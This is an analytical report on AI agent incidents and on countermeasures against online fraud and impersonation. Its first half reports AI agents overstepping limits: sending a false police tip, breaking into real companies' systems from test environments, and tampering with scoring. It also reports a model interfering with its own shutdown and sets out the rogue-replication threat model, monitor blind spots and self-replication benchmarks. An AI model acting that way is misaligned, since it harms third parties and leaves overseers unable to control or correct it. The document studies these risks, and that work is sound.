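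An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. The police did not explain why, so it is unclear whether their filter would catch another fake tip. They learned of the tip only on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it and nine days after Anthropic found it. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

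Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). In one case, a model could not get a university's public analysis tool to work, so it found another way to run its calculations on the university's server. Search Engine Journal also describes a test in which Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the last step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

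The Insider's Russian-language account, *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, adds that Anthropic's agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which officials did not process. It also reports that OpenAI had disclosed unintended activity by its agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

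Anthropic judged the real-world impact of its cases to be minimal, and nothing in the public record contradicts that. But a developer that runs tests in bulk could repeat the same mistake on many websites before anyone notices. An office that receives false tips or half-finished applications also has to deal with them even if no one meant harm, as curl's maintainers do with vulnerability reports.

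Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and to fix the problem. Previously, those affected depended on the company to find the incident in its own records and choose to tell them.

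### Break-ins from test environments

More serious incidents came from tests of hacking ability. In these tests, developers ask a model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, normally on a network sealed off from the internet. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from such a network through a previously unknown flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, over five days, an agent broke into several outside computers and then into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Christiano compares this incident to the early course of a takeover.

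Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and in August the company found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had left out. In every case, Claude could reach the internet without having to escape, because an outside testing partner's network had been left open by mistake. Claude had been told that there was no internet access.

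| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it failed to abort its task | Mostly treated them as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company that shared the fictional target's name, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
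| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept reasoning that the internet was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

These models had been told to carry out attacks, although nobody told them to attack real organisations. They also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how an agent would handle an ordinary task such as booking a flight. They are better evidence of what happens when a capable agent has a hard task, a wrong description of its surroundings and nobody watching. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

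Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped on its own. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers re-ran the research model from points in the original transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

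The researchers also edited Mythos 5's input to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

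Anthropic reported how many records it searched for these incidents, which companies usually leave out of case reports. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further incident as severe as the four. That suggests such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's testing. But the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth incident. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it would have classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

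Anthropic suspects that part of the cause is training tasks that models can cheat at. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on 80 real tasks of this kind. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its scoring. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations. The experiment supports an important part of Christiano's argument, that rewarding high scores can produce systems that do harm to get them. It does not show that such a system would try to keep power once it had its score.

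In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no aim beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The only aim in OpenAI's case also appears to have been a better test result. But leaving a sealed network through an unknown flaw takes more skill than leaving an open one, and it means a developer cannot rely on sealing the network to contain an agent.

### What an agent would need to persist

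All these agents ran on somebody else's money and computers. The takeover argument depends on systems that can keep running after their owners stop supporting them. Such an agent would need an income, computing power, accounts with service providers, and a way to avoid being switched off. It would also need a copy of its own model, which is easy to get if the model is open-weight but would normally have to be stolen if it is commercial. Anthropic reports that in the three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude did not copy itself to outside computers.

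*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 essay by METR, describes how such agents might multiply. They would earn money, for instance through fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves, while spreading out so that the authorities could not easily find them all. METR found no decisive barrier to this. In one of its examples, agents capture 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments to the wrong account. Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion to this fraud in 2024, so 5% would be about $140 million a year.

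A simple calculation shows what growth would depend on. Suppose the agents on one rented server earn e dollars a day, the server costs c dollars a day, and setting up another costs s dollars, including new accounts. If the agents reinvest everything, their numbers grow when

(e − c) / s > δ

where δ is the share of their servers that defenders shut down each day. If a server has eight chips that rent for $2 an hour each, c is $384. Let s be $500. With an income of $400 a day, the agents would shrink in number if defenders found more than about 3% of their servers a day. With $800 a day, defenders would have to find more than 83%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a modest improvement in earning power could matter so much. They also leave out limits on growth. Each new server needs fresh victims or customers, and stolen money still has to pass through banks and money mules.

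The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) has 20 groups of tasks that test whether models can obtain money and computing power, copy a model's files, and set up copies that keep running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when the researchers counted only the hardest version of each. Models could rent servers and write self-replicating programs, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably.

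Those success rates count a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts reaches 50% when the chance of success on each attempt is 6.7%. An agent may realistically get ten attempts at writing a program, which it can correct and run again, but it is less likely to get ten at an identity check, since a bank or cloud company may block an applicant after the first few failures. RepliBench also tested the steps separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete all of them in turn.

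In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute said models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%. It still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions.

The Mythos 5 incident offers newer evidence from the open internet. The model needed an email address to publish its software, and the first service it tried required a phone number. It tried several ways to raise money to buy one, and all of them failed. The Cambridge index lists many phone verifications at about ten cents each, so the sum it failed to raise may have been very small. It then got the email account without paying, so the lack of a phone number only delayed it. It did not need an income, because Anthropic was already paying for its computing power.

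Resistance to being switched off is the least understood requirement. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still interfered in 7 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model may have been trying to finish the problems, which would fit the persistence in Anthropic's later cases. Anthropic has also found models using blackmail in invented scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress in preventing it. None of these tests required a model to keep itself running afterwards.

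Moltbook gives a rough idea of what happens to agents when people lose interest in them. Of the 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous from early data, 474 (75%) posted nothing in the later part of the study. Li suggests that many were experiments their owners had abandoned. Some may have kept running elsewhere, but there is no sign that they found another way to pay their running costs.

However, an agent that nobody notices has no need to resist being switched off. The early Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. SecurityWeek reports that the run ended without human intervention, when the model used up its computing budget.

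## What happens when a condition is removed

The Opus 4.6 run ended because the model ran out of something it needed. Countermeasures try to create such shortages deliberately, by taking away phone numbers, models, audiences or money. Removing a condition also tests whether a route to harm depends on it. If it does, abuse should fall. If abuse continues much as before, either the abusers never needed the condition or they found a substitute.

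A countermeasure that takes away a resource sets an abuser back only by the difference between that resource and the next best substitute. For example, an abuser who can no longer buy a phone number for eight cents and buys one for ten cents instead pays two cents more.

### Phone numbers

Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 the vendors of verification codes had suspended sales of Russian numbers. The University of Cambridge reports that vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. At the index's average prices, a buyer who switched from Russian to British numbers would pay about $20 more per thousand accounts. The ban may have mattered more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where a foreign number could make a Russian target suspicious. This case shows that a law can stop open sales of one country's numbers, but not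 that anyone in Russia received fewer fraudulent messages.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law in April 2026, and its ban on SIM farms took effect six months later. The ban covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards. Anyone who possesses or supplies one without a legitimate reason faces an unlimited fine in England and Wales, or a £5,000 fine in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, reports eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen payment card details. The investigation began with a new way of spotting SIM farms that the phone company VodafoneThree had developed with the police. Although the news came out as the ban took effect, the arrests are therefore better evidence that detection works than that the ban does.

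It may be hard to tell whether the ban works. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the government's assessments of its own proposals, gave a "very weak" rating to the plans for evaluating a group of measures that included the ban. The Cambridge researchers suggest using their price index. If the price of a British code rose from 10 to 16 cents while the price in similar countries rose from 10 to 12, the ban might explain about 4 cents of the rise. But this would measure what accounts cost, not how much fraud people suffer, and a farm abroad could still supply other countries' numbers.

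Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) requires British phone companies to cap the number of messages that a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. According to PYMNTS's *Ofcom Announces New Rules to Combat Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026), the cap starts in January 2027 and does not cover services such as WhatsApp. The cap should make bulk texting harder, but it will probably do little about fake accounts, because a card that collects verification codes mostly receives messages.

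From September 2027, Latvia will require users of prepaid SIM cards to register. Latvian police say fraudsters used unregistered prepaid cards in about 30% of the cases they investigated (UA.News, *Latvia to require prepaid SIM card registration from 2027*). Even a perfectly enforced rule would not affect the other 70%. The rule will apply only to cards bought after it starts (Latvian parliament, *Priekšapmaksas SIM kartes turpmāk būs jāreģistrē*), so fraudsters have almost a year to stock up on unregistered cards.

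### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X began showing where each account is based, which made it harder for an operator to pose as a local. The labels quickly exposed some impostors, including accounts of supposed Trump-supporting American women that were based in Thailand, several of which later disappeared (Axios, 2025). X's head of product said users had opened the feature more than 360 million times, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025).

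One fan account with more than 580,000 followers gave its location as Mar-a-Lago, but X's label placed it in Eastern Europe. Fortune (2025) reports that the account kept posting and insisted it was the independent work of "one guy who loves this country". A foreign location does not prove that an account is part of a covert campaign, since some people abroad post about American politics for money. Researchers could test whether the labels reduce influence by comparing how fast exposed accounts and similar American ones gained followers before and after the labels appeared.

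X's location labels can also be wrong. X placed the American writer Hank Green in Japan, and Fortune (2025) notes that travel or a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, can cause such errors. Researchers who study covert accounts told Michigan Public (2025) that nobody should rely on the labels alone. Some users also faked screenshots to make real Americans look foreign.

When foreign operators evade the label, a larger share of the accounts X marks as foreign belong to Americans. Suppose 200 of 10,000 supposedly American accounts are foreign, and X wrongly marks 1% of the real American accounts as foreign. If no foreign operator hides, X marks all 200 foreign accounts and 98 American ones. If half of the operators buy a way around the label, X marks 100 foreign accounts and the same 98 American ones, so almost half of the accounts marked as foreign belong to Americans. The foreign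 accounts that evade detection also get a label that supports their claim to be American.

### Proof of personhood

A stricter approach would limit how many accounts one person can open. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could be done without revealing users' names to platforms. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's phone then stores a secret key. When they join a platform, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid key without revealing which one. It also produces a code that stays the same on that platform but differs on every other. The platform can use this code to refuse a second account, but two platforms can't compare codes to find out that they share a user.

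This would replace a cheap condition with an expensive one. At the index's average price for X, phone codes for 1,000 accounts cost about $100. Renting 1,000 people's credentials at, say, $20 each would cost $20,000, which a rich government could still pay. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a post, so its owner could let a model do all the writing.

The main loss of privacy comes at enrolment, because the issuer has to recognise people who have already enrolled. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting iris data in Spain. A government that issues credentials could refuse them to dissidents, and refugees without papers might struggle to get them. Adler and colleagues base their case on the system's design rather than on a measured fall in abuse.

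### Bans by AI companies and open-weight models

When an AI company bans an abuser, it removes one source of writing, translation or code, but it usually can't see what the person does next. OpenAI banned the accounts behind "Date Bait", a scam that it thought was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its report doesn't establish how long the gang went without a chatbot, or whether fewer people lost money after the ban.

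Abusers have several ways to get round a ban or a refusal. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT declined to help plan it, and OpenAI notes that operators may use different models for different stages of their work. OpenAI also banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, that had reached ChatGPT through VPNs. These cases show that determined operators can carry on, but not how many less determined ones gave up, because those who give up leave no further activity to report.

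Open-weight models limit what any ban can achieve, because their makers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimated that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap holds, keeping a new ability away from abusers gives defenders about three months to prepare. For much online abuse, the delay is shorter or zero. A romance scam doesn't need the best model, and Hackenburg and colleagues got strong persuasion from a small open-weight model from 2024. A ban should matter most for difficult break-ins, where the newest models have a real advantage.

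A developer can instead try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming in general can apparently work out much of what was removed. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material. The removal leaves security staff with a slightly weaker tool for testing their own systems.

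### Recommendations and royalties

A platform can leave AI content up but take away its audience or its income. Deezer takes away both, yet uploads of AI tracks still roughly tripled in a year. One likely reason is that uploaders can send the same track to many services at once, so losing income from one changes little.

Under a broader rule, Spotify has since 2024 paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. This removes the income from a flood of songs that nobody plays, but a fraudster with enough bots can get over the threshold. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs on several services. According to the indictment, Smith had calculated that 1,040 accounts playing 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that is about $1.2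 million a year.

If all those streams went to one service, they could give 241,000 tracks 1,000 plays each in a year. The threshold would hardly have affected an operation of that size, so finding the bots matters much more. The threshold also denies royalties to real musicians with very small audiences.

### Income from scam advertisements

A fraudster who buys advertisements doesn't need followers or help from the ranking system to reach victims. "Date Bait" found its victims this way, as do the people who use AI to copy the businessman Mark Cuban's face and voice to sell a supposed diabetes cure. Some buyers told Cuban they had already paid $294 for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*.

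The platform that sells the advertisements could remove this condition, but it earns money from them. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that users saw 15 billion scam advertisements a day (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Reuters later reported that about $3 billion of Meta's $18 billion in 2024 advertising revenue in China came from scams, gambling, pornography and other prohibited business, according to Fortune (2025).

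Reuters found that Meta banned an advertiser only when its system was at least 95% certain of fraud. Simple arithmetic shows what that threshold implies. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, L the platform's loss from leaving a fraudster alone, and W its loss from banning an honest customer. A ban is worthwhile to the platform when

p > W / (W + L)

A threshold of 95% makes sense only if W is 19 times L, for example if W is $1,900 and L is $100. If each fraudster also took $1,800 from victims and the platform had to bear that loss, L would be $1,900 and the threshold would fall to 50%. The platform would then ban many more fraudsters and many more honest businesses.

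Meta charged higher advertising prices to some suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold. This makes reaching victims more expensive, which should drive out the least profitable frauds, but Meta still earns money from those that stay. According to the documents, fines could reach $1 billion, compared with about $7 billion a year in revenue from the riskiest scam advertisements.

Meta calls the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive. It says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, and that complaints about them fell by more than half over 18 months. The number removed can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts appearances, because one advertisement can appear millions of times. The fall in complaints is more useful evidence, though it is Meta's own figure and many things changed at once. Meta also wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its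 advertising revenue by the end of 2026. Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reports that Rhode Island sued the company over scam advertisements in October, and that Meta calls the case "unfounded".

The documents are strong evidence about incentives, but their revenue figures don't separate AI-made advertisements from others, so they are weak evidence about AI. Schroeder and colleagues want to change these incentives by denying rule-breaking platforms access to advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes.

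### Marks and labels under the EU AI Act

People are easier to deceive when they can't tell where content came from. The EU's AI Act tries to remove this condition in two ways. Companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output. Those who publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that the content is artificial, but text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that most of these duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

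A voluntary code that the European Commission published in June tells companies how to comply. It asks for at least two layers of marking, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act*. One is signed information attached to the file, which a screenshot can remove. The other is a watermark in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels, and is harder to remove.

A text watermark works through word choice. A secret key divides the possible next words into two groups, and the model slightly prefers one of them. Someone with the key counts how many words, g, come from the preferred group in a text of T words. If the groups are equal in size, ordinary text should contain about T/2 of them, and the evidence for a watermark is

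z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Suppose a watermarked model picks preferred words 70% of the time. A 200-word text would contain 140 of them, for a z-score of 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million human texts would reach by chance. A 20-word comment would contain 14 and score 1.8, and about 6% of human comments would score at least that high. If somebody rewrote three-quarters of the longer text, its score would fall to about 1.4.

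Watermarks therefore suit essays better than the short comments that fake accounts post. An abuser can also remove them by rewording the text, translating it into another language and back, or running it through an open-weight model on their own computer (Infostart, *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket*, 2026). The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories, but not Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek or xAI. The legal duty applies to providers in the EU whether or not they sign.

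A more basic problem with visible labels is that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to use them (Jones Walker, *Label Me This*, 2026). If honest publishers label their AI content and fraudsters don't, some readers may start to treat a missing label as a sign that something is real. It is too early to measure whether this happens, or whether labels reduce deception at all.

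### Sexual images made without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned some AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers a general image tool if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A case like Grok's would clearly test the ban. But the rule on adults covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it may not cover the many pictures of people in swimwear or underwear that CCDH counted.

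The American law, the Take It Down Act, applies later, once an image is online. It criminalizes publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces the removal requirement. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC was asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that missed the deadline.

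The law shortens the time an image stays up, but only after the victim finds it. CCDH estimated that Grok posted roughly 550,000 sexualised images every 48 hours. A platform could meet every deadline during such a surge and still have hundreds of thousands of images on display. An abuser can also alter a picture slightly so it no longer counts as an identical copy, or move it to a site that ignores American law.

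Platforms have a reason to remove too much, because they risk a fine if they wrongly keep an image up, while the law protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Experts cited by techyes (2026) warn that the policy could do little for victims and could help people censor others. The Chinese operators who planned mass complaints against Hui Bo could use the policy this way.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

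The best evidence that removing a condition reduces harm still comes from Grok. X cut the number of sexualised images shown publicly by changing its own product, and users had no equally easy substitute. Most other measures leave abusers with a close substitute, or are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's registration ban | Vendors stopped openly selling Russian numbers; no figures on harm | People who want a second number for privacy have fewer choices |
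| UK ban on SIM farms | Mostly rationale | Businesses that use several SIM cards in one device may have to justify it |
| Country labels | Exposed some impostors; effect on their influence unknown | Wrong labels, false accusations and less privacy for people in exile |
| Proof of personhood | Rationale only | Identity or iris checks, and exclusion of people who cannot pass them |
| Bans by AI companies | Cut off known accounts; some operations continued | Companies monitor conversations and can ban the wrong customer |
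| Removing hacking material from training | One test score fell by 9.5 points | Weaker help for defenders |
| Limits on recommending or paying for AI music | Low listening on Deezer, with no comparison group | Musicians lose listeners or income, some through detector errors |
| Checks on advertisers | Meta reports fewer complaints, but does not isolate the cause | Paperwork and mistaken bans, which small businesses can least afford |
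| EU marks and labels | Rationale, plus technical tests of watermarks | Extra work for publishers who comply |
| 48-hour removal | Mostly rationale | Wrongful removal of lawful images |
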